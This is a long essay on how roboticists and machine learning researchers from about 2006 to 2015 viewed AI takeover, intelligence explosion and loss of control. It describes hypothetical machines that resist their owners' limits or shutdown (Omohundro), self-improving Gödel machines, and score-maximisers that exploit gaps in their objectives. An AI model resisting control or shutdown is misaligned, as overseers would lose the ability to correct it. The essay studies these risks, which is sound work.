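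He did not try to answer them and moved on to areas where he thought the problems were more important and evident, such as unemployment, addiction to robot servants, surgery, patents that might make robots too expensive for many people, terrorism, and the question of who is responsible when a robot does harm.

The IEEE RAS Technical Committee on Roboethics kept to similar subjects afterwards. In its call for papers for the 2011 workshop, the committee described it as the fourth in a series held every two years. Arkin and others organised the 2009 workshop in Kobe. Their suggested topics, reprinted in Moral Machines' *Roboethics Workshop at IEEE Conference in Japan* (2008), included the job market, robots and children, robots and the elderly, liability, and how to identify a robot that acts on its own. They said they would also consider other topics, so a paper on takeover would have been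 eligible.

### Ten years ahead

The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) came out of EURON's workshop in Genoa early that year and had contributions from more than 50 people. Veruggio presented it as a preliminary list of sensitive problems. In the introduction, he predicts that humanity will spend this century alongside "the first alien intelligence we have ever come into contact with", meaning robots, and reports that the public was already asking whether robots could endanger humankind. A later chapter describes a robot that equals or surpasses human intelligence as one of the field's most ambitious aims.

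Veruggio limited the Roadmap to developments within about ten years, because he thought the state of the art allowed reasonable inferences over that period. He considered it "premature" to deal with consciousness, free will, dignity or emotions in robots, so he left out the debates about whether robots have rights and whether we would be treating them as slaves. The Roadmap assigns its duties to the people who design, make and use robots.

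The ethics group's ten-year limit excluded takeover without any argument about whether takeover was possible. The limit was also a choice, since the technical roadmap for robotics research that EURON was preparing at the same time covered 20 years.

The list of premature subjects shows that the contributors pictured a distant future of robots with consciousness and a sense of dignity, whom people could mistreat. The safety writers' argument requires neither trait, since Omohundro's chess robot could resist its owner without feeling anything. Setting aside conscious robots therefore leaves the risk of losing control. Only the time limit excludes that risk, and it was reasonable for the decade it covered because no machine of 2016 was close to taking over.

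Veruggio also recommended the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures against a threat even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. Taken literally, it could have justified some early work on takeover. But the contributors did not want precaution to paralyse science, and the principle sets no threshold for how unlikely or distant a threat must be before one may ignore it.

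### Brakes, black boxes and serial numbers

The Roadmap covers eight kinds of robot and lists benefits, problems and recommendations for most of them. For humanoids, the problems include unpredictable behaviour, criminals who tamper with a robot's controls, unemployment, and children who become too attached. It also warns that long before humanoids become conscious, they could be "an extraordinary tool used to control human beings". In that scenario, some people use the robots to gain power over others.

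Veruggio came close to the safety writers' concerns when he recommended that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy whenever its correct behaviour is not guaranteed. He also wanted robots to have recorders like an aircraft's black box, and serial numbers like a car's. His reason was that robots would learn from experience and so might act in ways their designers had not foreseen. The abstract of a later article, Veruggio (2010), in *Roboethics*, makes the point more strongly, describing theoretical as well as practical limits on our ability to explain, predict and control robots that learn.

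Bostrom could have agreed with all of that, but he and Omohundro differed from Veruggio over what an operator could do about it. The Roadmap treats a limit on autonomy as a feature that engineers can install, like a brake on a car. Omohundro asked whether a capable machine would let anyone impose that limit. No robot in 2006 could plan to stop its operator from limiting it, so Veruggio's recommendation was adequate for every robot he was writing about. It would fail only with a machine that could anticipate being limited, and he had put off considering such machines.

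In the chapter on networks, Veruggio expected all robots to be connected to the web, and counted it as a benefit that a large team of robots could keep working after losing most of its members. The problems he listed were hackers, privacy, liability, dependence on complex systems and unpredictable behaviour by the team. He did not list the problem that such a team would also be hard to switch off.

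### What "long-term" meant

The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui listened to two days of debate at Sanremo and found three attitudes among the roboticists. Some had no interest in ethics because they considered their work strictly technical. Others asked short-term questions, such as whether robots would respect social conventions and help elderly people. The rest had long-term concerns, and Veruggio's examples are the "digital divide" between rich and poor countries and between young and old. This group wondered whether industrialised countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones.

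Safety writers used "long-term" to refer to the survival of humanity, so someone who moved between the two groups could misunderstand the term. None of Cerqui's three attitudes is a fear of takeover. This suggests that few people at Sanremo argued that takeover was a risk, but the published summaries do not give the number of people who held each view. The typology would also leave out anyone who worried about takeover privately.

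Elsewhere, the Roadmap lists four views of what robots are: that they are only machines, that they have an ethical dimension because technology is part of being human, that they can be moral agents without having minds, and that they are a new species that will surpass people. The last view came from J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology. "Our machines will be better than us", Hall wrote, "and we will be better for having created them." He thought that people could build machines with better moral sense and better intellects than their own, and would then have a duty to do so.

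Like Moravec, Hall imagined machines as humanity's successors, but with a more comforting outcome. That outcome depends on builders making the machines good as well as clever. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that they could make the machines clever without making them good. The Roadmap has no corresponding entry for people who expected machines to surpass us and feared the result.

The contributors had probably heard of such people. The Roadmap's bibliography lists Joy's essay and works by Moravec and Kurzweil. It also lists Bostrom's 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which describes a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Whoever compiled the bibliography therefore knew of a paper on loss of control, though they and the other contributors may not have read it.

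### Machines too stupid to trust

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, became one of the best-known critics of military robots. *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (Sharkey, 2008), published in *Science*, named autonomous weapons and the care of children and the elderly as the two main areas of ethical risk.

Companies in Japan and South Korea were developing robots that could watch children, talk to them and raise an alarm if they wandered off. In tests, most children preferred a robot to a teddy bear. Sharkey feared that, because the robots would keep children physically safe, parents might leave their children without human contact for many hours or even days. Researchers cannot test the effects of this on children, but infant monkeys that could attach themselves only to inanimate substitutes had developed severe social problems.

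Coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had deployed more than 5,000 mobile robots, mostly for surveillance and bomb disposal. A person still decided when the armed ones fired. The US armed services wanted machines that could find and destroy targets by themselves, partly because one soldier cannot steer several robots at once. Sharkey objected that no computer could tell combatants from civilians at close quarters. Programmers also had no clear definition to work from, because the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

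Sharkey worried about machines with too little intelligence. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reported his complaint that the armed forces got their ideas about AI from science fiction, which in this case had made people too trusting rather than too afraid. He told New Scientist the same year that robotics exploits our readiness to see machines as animals or people, according to a repost titled *Interview with Robotics expert Noel Sharkey*. He saw no evidence that machines would ever overtake us. GlobalSpec's *Why AI is a Dangerous Dream* (2009) summarised the future he feared as one of "unintelligent, unfeeling robot carers and soldiers".

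If Sharkey was right, better AI would reduce some of these dangers, since a robot that could recognise civilians would be less likely to shoot them. Better AI would, however, increase the danger the safety writers described. The two concerns are compatible, because people may, in different decades, hand decisions to machines that are not capable enough to make them and to machines that are too intelligent to control.

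Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took the opposite side on weapons. Robohub's *Robot ethics (Part 1) with Noel Sharkey* (2009) introduced him and Sharkey as experts with "often-opposing views". Arkin thought robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers, who can act out of fear or revenge. He designed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each proposed use of lethal force against the laws of war and the mission's orders, and block any that broke them.

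Part of Arkin's case was that a robot does not need to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure in a doorway, while a robot can wait until it has identified the figure, even if waiting gets it destroyed. Omohundro had argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, but he was describing a different design. Arkin's robot chooses an action for the present situation within fixed limits, while Omohundro's machine chooses whatever will best serve its goal over its whole future. An army that gave its robots long-term goals could lose the advantage Arkin was counting on.

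Veruggio's view was closer to Sharkey's. *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2010), an interview published by an Austrian military institute, discussed whether robots should have a "license to kill". Veruggio thought the decision too grave for any one nation to make alone. He said that all software has bugs, and that a bug in an armed robot matters more than one in a word processor. He also warned that an enemy could hack such robots and turn them against their owners. Veruggio had human hackers in mind, whereas Bostrom later mentioned hacked weapons as one way an AI might gain power.

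### Every robot has an owner

In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of Britain's robotics, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities brought together a group of experts to write rules for robots. Unlike Asimov's fictional laws, which the robots themselves obey, these five principles apply to people. In summary:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
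2. Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, so their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured objects. Designers should not deceive vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that a robot is a machine.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

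The group also promised to contact journalists who published mistaken stories about robots.

These are sensible rules for deciding who is legally liable. If a care robot drops a patient, the manufacturer cannot blame the robot. But a company can be legally responsible for a machine it can no longer stop. The rules describe robots as always having someone in charge, and the safety writers were asking whether that would remain true.

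The roboticist Tony Prescott later disputed the idea behind the first principle. In *Robots are not just tools*, he argued that the line between real and artificial psychological abilities "may prove to be baseless over time", and that AI has "no obvious ceiling at below-human level". He was mainly concerned with how people would relate to robots, but his objection is also relevant to takeover because the principles fit only machines that remain tools.

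### Winfield's chain of ifs

Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, who had helped write the EPSRC principles, answered the safety writers directly in August 2014. In *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, a newspaper article that Robohub republished in part, Winfield (2014) said that the "doomsayers" who expected machines like Skynet to overwhelm humanity were wrong. The summary line on The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2014) said more mildly that people should be cautious but "can maintain control".

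Winfield argued that the risk depended on a chain of conditions. People would have to build an AI equal to a human, and the AI would have to understand fully how it worked and use that knowledge to make itself superintelligent. It would then have to start consuming resources, by accident or from malice, and people would have to fail to shut it down. He concluded that the risk was improbable, though not impossible.

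Winfield allowed for an accident, and so addressed loss of control, which Brooks's essay of the same year barely discussed. Although Winfield had spent years building robots, none of his conditions concerns bodies, batteries or factories, and a programmer could have made the same argument.

Winfield's list of five conditions does not show that the outcome is improbable, though, because that depends on how likely each condition is. If each had an even chance once the earlier ones had come true, the outcome would have a probability of about 3%. If each had a 90% chance, the probability would be about 59%. The last condition also depends on the earlier ones, because a superintelligent machine would be harder to unplug than an ordinary computer.

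A few weeks later Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, argued that worrying about the singularity took attention away from climate change and bioterrorism. "Privileging the hypothesis" was Yudkowsky's own term for the mistake of singling out one possibility without enough evidence. Winfield compared the singularity to faster-than-light travel. If someone described the terrible ways people might misuse such a technology, listeners might want to stop the research, forgetting that nobody knew how to build it.

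The comparison with faster-than-light travel is a good reply to anyone who treats a frightening story as evidence, but it is a weaker guide to probability. Faster-than-light travel conflicts with well-tested physics, while human brains prove that matter can produce human-level intelligence, and no known law of nature prevents a machine from exceeding it. The point about attention is stronger, since climate change was already happening in 2014.

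### Fear as a score

Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) usually treated the fear of robots as a fact about people, and studied who was afraid and whether the fear changed how someone behaved near a robot. Their best-known questionnaire is the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which the Japanese psychologist Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues published in 2006 after testing it on university students.

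People taking the test rate 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six are about dealing with robots, three about robots with emotions, and five about robots' influence on society. One of the last five is "I feel that in the future society will be dominated by robots." Another is that something bad might happen if robots developed into living beings. The other three are about robots having real emotions, people depending too much on robots, and robots being a bad influence on children.

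Researchers normally add up the five answers, which gives a total between 5 and 25. A person who strongly disagrees that robots will dominate society but strongly agrees with the other four statements scores 21, so a high score does not show that someone expects a takeover. Only the answers to the statement about domination could show that, and even they leave unclear whether respondents took "dominated" to mean ruled by robots or merely full of them.

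In 2007 Christoph Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues reported a survey of attitudes toward robots among 467 people in seven countries, about half of them reached through online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. This fits poorly with the Roadmap, in which Veruggio wrote that stories of rebellious machines recur in European literature, whereas in Japanese mythology machines are always friendly. Such a difference in stories need not produce a difference in attitudes. Members of the Aibo communities were more positive than other respondents, perhaps because people who like robots join such groups.

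Nomura and colleagues followed this in 2012 with the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, named after the fear that an artificial creature will turn on its maker. It covers only humanoid robots. Its first survey, in Japan, measured general anxiety separately from worry about social risks, along with trust in developers and hopes for robots in daily life.

Neither questionnaire tests whether the fears are justified. A robot designer can use the scores to make a machine that people will tolerate in a hospital, whether or not robots will one day dominate society. But the method counts the belief that they will as part of a negative attitude, alongside nervousness about standing in front of a robot. The belief adds the same points to a person's score whether it came from reading Bostrom or watching *The Terminator*.

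### Dismissed, or out of scope?

The Roadmap suggests that roboethicists and HRI researchers chose subjects that happened to leave out takeover, rather than dismissing it. Its contributors explained that they stopped at ten years because of how far ahead they could see. Rafael Capurro, a philosopher of information, ranked the subjects similarly in *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011), calling the questions that robots already raised "theoretically less ambitious but practically more important" than the possibility of creating moral machines.

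When roboticists gave personal opinions on AI takeover, they were often dismissive. Brian Duffy, who built social robots and had spoken at Sanremo, acknowledged a fear that machines would cause human extinction. But in *Fundamental Issues in Social Robotics* (2006), he called the idea of machines taking over the world a "sensationalist perspective" that tended to ignore the differences between machines and living things. The main difference he cited was that an animal grows and produces its own parts, whereas a machine is assembled from parts made separately. He also thought people were better than machines at making good decisions with incomplete information.

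Duffy's point about components resembles the factory claim, that an AI would keep needing the human economy to make its parts, but he did not make that claim himself. He used the difference to argue that a robot's likeness to a person will always be only an analogy, and a machine could take power without being much like a person.

Veruggio's position seems to have hardened. In 2005 he had called the alarms justified. Five years later, in the interview with Veruggio and Operto, he classed the idea that robots will rebel among the "legends", and blamed roboticists who repeated such stories out of narcissism or a wish to be philosophers. He worried that the legends might lead people to obstruct research. Like Brooks, he appealed to embodiment, but he used it to argue that a robot could never turn into a human being, since an intelligence develops in a body and cannot be separated from it. That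 may be true, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a superintelligence becoming human.

In *Model behaviour*, Veruggio did expect machines to overtake people in some respects. He wrote that when machines can think and reason, "we will lose our advantage over them". He was discussing employment, and concluded that machines would do tasks faster and more accurately than any person.

The official documents don't mention takeover, but that is weak evidence of what their contributors believed. The personal statements are good evidence that several prominent people rejected the idea, though most of them had in mind a robot uprising or a machine that becomes a person. Only Winfield in this group addressed loss of control, and he did so when *Superintelligence* was already on sale in Britain or about to be.

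Nobody appears to have counted how often papers in the robotics or HRI proceedings of the period mention takeover, so claims that the field ignored it rest on impressions, but small samples can be checked by hand. The Roadmap refers to rebellion once, in its sentence about European literature, and never uses the words "takeover", "singularity" or "superintelligence". In December 2006 the *International Review of Information Ethics* published an issue on ethics and robotics, which included *Roboethics*, a shorter account of the Roadmap by Veruggio and Operto (2006). Capurro reprinted the abstracts of the issue's 13 articles, and only Duffy's mentions the extinction of humanity.

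## Machine learning researchers and the intelligence explosion

The roboethicists' ten-year limit excluded takeover, but the main American society for AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), discussed it officially. In 2008 it set up a 25-member panel on the long-term effects of AI. The members considered whether machines might one day start an intelligence explosion, and on the whole they doubted it.

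The panel published little of its reasoning. Individual machine learning researchers explained their views over the next few years, mostly in interviews and online discussions. They disagreed about whether a learning system could improve its ability to learn, whether success at narrow tasks would lead to general intelligence, and whether anyone could do anything useful about the danger so early.

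### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then AAAI's president, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists members from both professions. Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and David McAllester worked mainly on machine learning. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon built soccer-playing robots, and Thrun, Stone and Ng had worked in both fields. None of the safety writers was a member. Because the members reported jointly, their report cannot show whether the roboticists were more doubtful than the machine learning researchers.

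Nineteen members of the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) hoped to write something as crisp as the biologists' report, but thought the two situations very different. The biologists had met soon after a moratorium on their experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought only non-experts felt any urgency.

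The panel divided into three subgroups. The first considered the pace of AI, public concerns about it and whether people could keep control. The second studied nearer-term problems, such as privacy and programs that cannot explain their reasoning. It also considered the possibility of malware that would study a person for a long time and then act in secret, and wanted researchers to prepare defences before criminals tried to use it. The third considered legal and ethical questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and what happens when a machine appears to care about someone but has no feelings.

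The subgroup on control reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Its members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", which would help researchers judge how likely one was. The subgroup suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

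Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation, apart from their remarks about slow progress. The subgroup's advice also fits poorly with its call for a definition. If researchers had not yet defined an intelligence explosion well enough to estimate its likelihood, they had a weak basis for assuring the public that it was unlikely.

At least one panelist, McAllester, has expressed a very different view. According to a newspaper report quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post that collected such opinions, he thought machines would inevitably design smarter versions of themselves, and considered this "incredibly dangerous". Dietterich told GiveWell in 2014 that the panel had been interesting but had not produced many concrete results. He also doubted that AI researchers were especially well suited to judging safety. The developers of jet propulsion, he said, may not have been the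 best people to predict whether others would use it to break speed records or to build bombers.

### Can a machine learn to learn better?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist working in Switzerland, thought researchers already had a design for a self-improving machine. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, which Kruel published in June 2011, he described his "Gödel machine", named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works like this:

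1. The machine starts with a program for its task, a formula that scores outcomes, and a routine that searches for mathematical proofs.
2. The routine tries to prove that some change to the machine's code would raise its expected score, given its limited computing power.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search.

Schmidhuber proposed starting the machine with an algorithm by Marcus Hutter that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it. If the fastest program needs *t* steps, Hutter's needs at most (1 + ε)*t* + *c*, where ε can be as small as one likes and *c* stays the same however large the case is. But *c* is enormous, because the algorithm finds good programs by working through possible proofs in order of length. There are 2^1,000 strings of 1,000 bits, or about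 10^301, so finding even a proof of that length could take longer than the age of the universe.

Schmidhuber said that this overhead matters for many real-world problems because they are so small, but he thought practical versions might come soon. He rated the chance that an AI would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days as high for the next few decades. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe people out, he answered, "Low for the next few months."

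Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was less sure about the speed. He had proved that very powerful prediction algorithms exist but that nobody can discover them by mathematics alone. A machine that changed itself only after finding a proof might therefore miss some of the best changes. Legg told Kruel that the people who understood the first human-level AI would probably make it significantly superhuman themselves, and that the machine would then start improving itself. After that, progress might be very fast or impossible, since even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power.

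How much a machine can improve by repeated redesign depends heavily on whether the gains shrink. In a hypothetical case where every redesign makes a machine 50% better, ten redesigns make it about 58 times as good. If the first redesign adds 50%, the second 25%, the third 12.5% and so on, ten redesigns make it only about 2.4 times as good, and further ones add almost nothing. Nobody in 2011 had measurements that could show which pattern was more realistic.

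Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher then at Rutgers University, told Kruel that the chance of a human-level AI making itself vastly superhuman was essentially zero within days and 1% within five years. He did not think introspection could speed up intelligence, because intelligence involves trying things in the world and seeing what works. He said that simulation is excellent for proposing solutions but cannot replace the real world for evaluating them. He added that the world is its own best model, a saying Brooks had used to defend robots without maps.

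Littman's argument works well for inventions such as Yudkowsky's molecular machines, which somebody has to build and test. It works less well for improvements to the learning program itself, because a programmer can change a learning algorithm, run it on stored data and see within hours whether it makes fewer mistakes. An AI could do the same. The need for physical experiments therefore limits how fast a machine can learn about the world, but not necessarily how fast it can improve its own learning algorithm.

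Dietterich told GiveWell that he saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, though he did not rule it out. His doubts came from experience with intelligent systems, most of which, he said, could not run indefinitely because they ran out of memory. He had worked on CALO, a DARPA-funded software office assistant that filled its disks in about a week. He added that hardly anyone was studying how a machine should forget so that its memories would not overload it.

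A disk twice as large would have given CALO two weeks of storage instead of one, so storage alone would not have made it much more capable. But Dietterich was describing a machine that accumulates experiences. A machine that rewrites its own methods, as the safety writers described, might also find a better way of forgetting.

Yann LeCun, who had become head of Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, questioned whether machine intelligence would keep growing exponentially. Early in 2015 he borrowed a point from Neil Gershenfeld, an MIT physicist who made the same case in *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015). New technologies often grow exponentially at first and then level off as they reach some limit, in an S-shaped curve. A quantity might, for example, start at 1, nearly double each year at first and never exceed 1,000. After five years it would be about 31, and hardly anyone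 could tell that from the 32 that true doubling would give. After 15 years it would be about 970, while true doubling would give 32,768.

Littman joked about the same mistake. The time needed to solve a hard logic problem called 3-SAT grows as *c*^*n*, where *n* is the number of variables, and over several decades researchers had lowered *c* from 2. He once extended a graph of this trend and found that *c* would fall below 1 in 2050, when large problems would take less time than small ones. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2050 and admitted that he had taken the date from this graph.

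Both examples are good warnings against extending a trend forever, but they do not show where machine intelligence will level off. A plateau far above human ability would be enough for the safety writers' argument.

### From one task to many

Michael Jordan, of the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the most respected people in machine learning. He worked in the part of the field closest to statistics, as did Larry Wasserman of Carnegie Mellon, another of Kruel's interviewees. Jordan told Gomes (2014), in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, that luckily he never met believers in the singularity. He considered the subject part philosophy and part literature, not an academic discipline. He enjoyed it the way he enjoyed science fiction, but he had never seen it produce an idea for an algorithm.

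Jordan later objected to the article's headline. Bob (2014) sided with Jordan on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Gomes replied in the comments that he had recorded the conversation and that Jordan had approved everything except the headline and the opening paragraph, so the quotations are probably reliable.

Jordan judged the idea of the singularity by whether it helped him do research. That is a reasonable way for a busy scientist to choose what to read, but a forecast can be right without helping anyone build what it predicts. Jordan did not say whether he thought this one was right.

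Jordan's remarks on the state of the field are more relevant to general intelligence. Deep learning, he said, was largely a new name for neural networks from the 1980s, and its methods owed almost nothing to an understanding of the brain. It could identify an object in a picture but could not deal with a cluttered scene or with questions such as "What if I sit down on that?" Jordan thought researchers first applied each technology to a small problem and gradually extended it to larger ones, as they had with vision systems, which started with faces, and speech recognisers, which started with single words. Even with a billion dollars to spend on language, he would have picked a limited subject such as geography. His example of a question that search engines could not handle was "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?"

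This was a fair description of how machine learning had developed up to 2014, but a poor guide to what came next. Developers trained large language models on text about almost everything, and the models improved at many subjects at once instead of mastering geography and then moving on to law. Jordan was right that the basic technique was decades old, but with much more data and computing power, old techniques were enough to build a system that can answer his question about rivers.

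Jaron Lanier, who had worked on face recognition, had another reason to think these successes were less impressive than they seemed. In *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier 2014), he pointed out that machine translation depended on examples from millions of human translators, and needed new ones every day as slang and current events changed. The program looked like an independent intelligence only to people who forgot about the translators. He was mainly concerned that nobody paid them. Like the upkeep claim, his point also suggests that an AI would go on needing people, though for their words rather than for repairs. That dependence would not necessarily stop a machine from doing harm with what it had already learned.

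LeCun was optimistic about deep learning but impatient with anyone who claimed to have solved general intelligence. In a May 2014 Reddit question-and-answer session, excerpted in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he advised people to ask them for their error rates on standard image tests. The remaining problems he listed were learning from unlabelled data, combining learning with reasoning, and understanding language and video, none of which involved building better robot bodies.

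### Whether it was too early to act

LeCun also took a question in that session about Yudkowsky's work on making AI friendly. He said machines were still very far from being intelligent enough to threaten human existence, so there was time to think about the problem, but people had to take it very seriously. He expected AI to arrive gradually. His answer was closer to the safety writers' position than his later reputation suggests, since he disagreed with them mainly about how much time was left.

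Littman thought work on provably friendly AI was impossible as well as premature. Kruel had asked whether researchers should find out how to make AI provably friendly before building general intelligence. Littman replied that even humans are not provably friendly to each other, despite thousands of years of practice at negotiating. He ranked AI well below physics experiments and biological agents as a scientific danger. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he still expected human-level machines eventually, but considered them very far off and saw little value in working on long-term risk.

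Schmidhuber agreed that proof was hopeless, but his reason was that once someone published a practical self-improving program, many users would give it many different goals, some of which would conflict with human ones. He expected physics and the supply of resources to determine which machines multiplied, and the survivors to define in hindsight which values were good. A reader of the interview was shocked that he had not drawn the obvious conclusion that nobody should publish such a program. Schmidhuber's reasoning resembles Moravec's account of competing robot companies, but it does not depend on robots.

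Legg was the most worried of the three and the most torn about what to do. He told Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He thought the chance of human extinction within about a year of that point might be 5% or 50%, and said nobody had a good estimate. According to TIME, he later raised the risks with DeepMind job applicants to see how they would react.

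Legg described AI safety research as a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so abstract analysis of its safety would be shaky. But if they waited until the danger was obvious, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. That risk weakens the case for waiting, because cooperation may be hardest just when researchers are best able to understand the machine.

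Dietterich told GiveWell that research grants would probably attract academics to safety work, and that he would welcome meetings between computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists. He was interested in machines that work alone but consult a person about difficult decisions, which requires the machine to recognise when a decision is difficult. He also mentioned research by Oren Etzioni and Dan Weld, who had found that something like Asimov's laws would be hard to implement because it is hard for a program to determine whether an action will indirectly injure someone. Researchers could work on both problems with the machines they already had.

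Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, defended the safety writers in November 2014, in a comment on Lanier's essay published by the website Edge. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) takes its title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Brooks had also commented, and Russell replied that the time between an authority calling something "impossible" and the breakthrough may be hours, not centuries. The story is a good reply to confident forecasts of delay, but it doesn't show how often such breakthroughs happen.

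Russell's main argument, which did not depend on timing, was that a machine that maximises a score will often push anything the score leaves out to an extreme. If a city tells a system to supply water at full pressure for the lowest cost but forgets to mention purity, the system will stop buying chlorine. It need not be malicious or conscious to do this, and a more capable system would find more such savings. Russell wanted researchers to aim for machines whose goals provably match human values, an aim Littman and Schmidhuber had considered hopeless.

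Four days later, MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) argued that some of the other participants had misunderstood the usual case for AI risk, and suggested that they had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*.

### When machines began to see

In early 2015, Bart Selman gave a talk about how opinion had changed since he and Horvitz chaired the AAAI panel. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panelists had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he reported, a "good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He gave no count, so this is one well-placed person's impression.

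Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work. For 50 years researchers had written programs that could plan, reason and search, assuming that something else would supply information about the programs' surroundings, but usually nothing could. Selman wrote that even Thrun's 2005 desert car had driven around "blind". Once a program could recognise a cup or a person through a camera, engineers could connect it to decades of existing planning software. He described the RoboBrain project, in which robots learned to recognise what people were doing from video, anticipated what those people would do next and planned sequences of hundreds of actions.

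Selman concluded that AI systems were at last becoming "grounded in the world". Only a few months earlier, Brooks had cited the lack of such grounding as a reason for calm. Both thought grounding mattered, but Brooks wanted much more of it. Selman thought that a program that reliably labeled cats "cat" had begun to connect its symbols to things, but Brooks did not think this amounted to understanding cats.

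Anyone who accepts Brooks's argument should worry more as machines acquire grounding, so the disagreement was partly about how much grounding machines already had. Selman listed the deeper meaning of language and common sense as important unknowns, and gave the example of a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A program needs some knowledge of Styrofoam to work out that "it" means the table. Neither man foresaw that language models would learn to handle such sentences mainly by reading, before robots could tidy a house.

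Selman also saw the success of neural networks as support for Moravec, who had argued that progress in AI depended mostly on faster computers. The central ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to succeed. Many researchers had given up on them in the meantime, and the field had not predicted their return. This is a reason to doubt the same researchers' intuitions about which other advances were far away.

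Although the mood had changed, Selman found no consensus on what to do. He thought that AI would be harder to restrict than recombinant DNA had been. Biologists could physically contain their experiments, whereas face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomous software. He preferred safeguards, such as proofs that a system will stay within set limits or a separate program that monitors it while it runs. The AAAI panel had recommended research on verification in 2009 despite its scepticism, so worried and unworried researchers could support some of the same work.

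### What the sceptics shared with roboticists

Machine learning sceptics and roboticists both knew how poorly their systems coped outside the task they were built for, and both expected gradual progress that would leave time to correct mistakes. Both were also tired of comparisons with films. Littman's group sometimes used robots to demonstrate its algorithms, because people found robots easier to follow than equations. He told Kruel that after every demonstration someone asked whether this was the first step toward Skynet, which ended any useful discussion. So although his research was on learning, the takeover scenario he encountered most often was an uprising.

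The machine learning researchers also made their own arguments about memory, diminishing returns and the difference between classifying pictures and understanding them. They were wary of hype for professional reasons too. Jordan predicted a "big-data winter" within two to five years, in which disappointed investors would abandon the field, and Lanier recalled that earlier winters had destroyed careers. Someone who has watched funding disappear after extravagant promises may well distrust extravagant warnings, because they assume that the promises will come true.

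Machine learning researchers who doubted takeover hardly ever mentioned hands, batteries, power stations or factories. Littman came closest when he insisted on experiments in the real world, but he was explaining why a machine could not quickly become superintelligent, not why a superintelligent machine would be powerless. Researchers could therefore doubt takeover without having worked on robots, though that work may have given roboticists an additional reason for doubt.

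Leading machine learning researchers remain divided in 2026. Bengio warns of catastrophe, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls recursive self-improvement "insane" in Chicago's Morning Answer's *David Krueger on AI*. But Littman said in September 2025, in Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman*, that "Programs are not in charge". Almost all the AI leaders whom reporters questioned privately for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said their greatest worry was that a malicious person might create a deadly pathogen with AI's help.

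## What surveys and interviews show about the size of the difference

People asked Brooks, Winfield, Legg and Littman for their opinions because they were prominent, and they may not have been typical of their professions. Measuring the difference would require asking many roboticists and machine learning researchers the same question about takeover, which nobody seems to have done, either before 2015 or since. The existing surveys either compare the two fields on another subject or cover the danger without reporting roboticists' answers separately.

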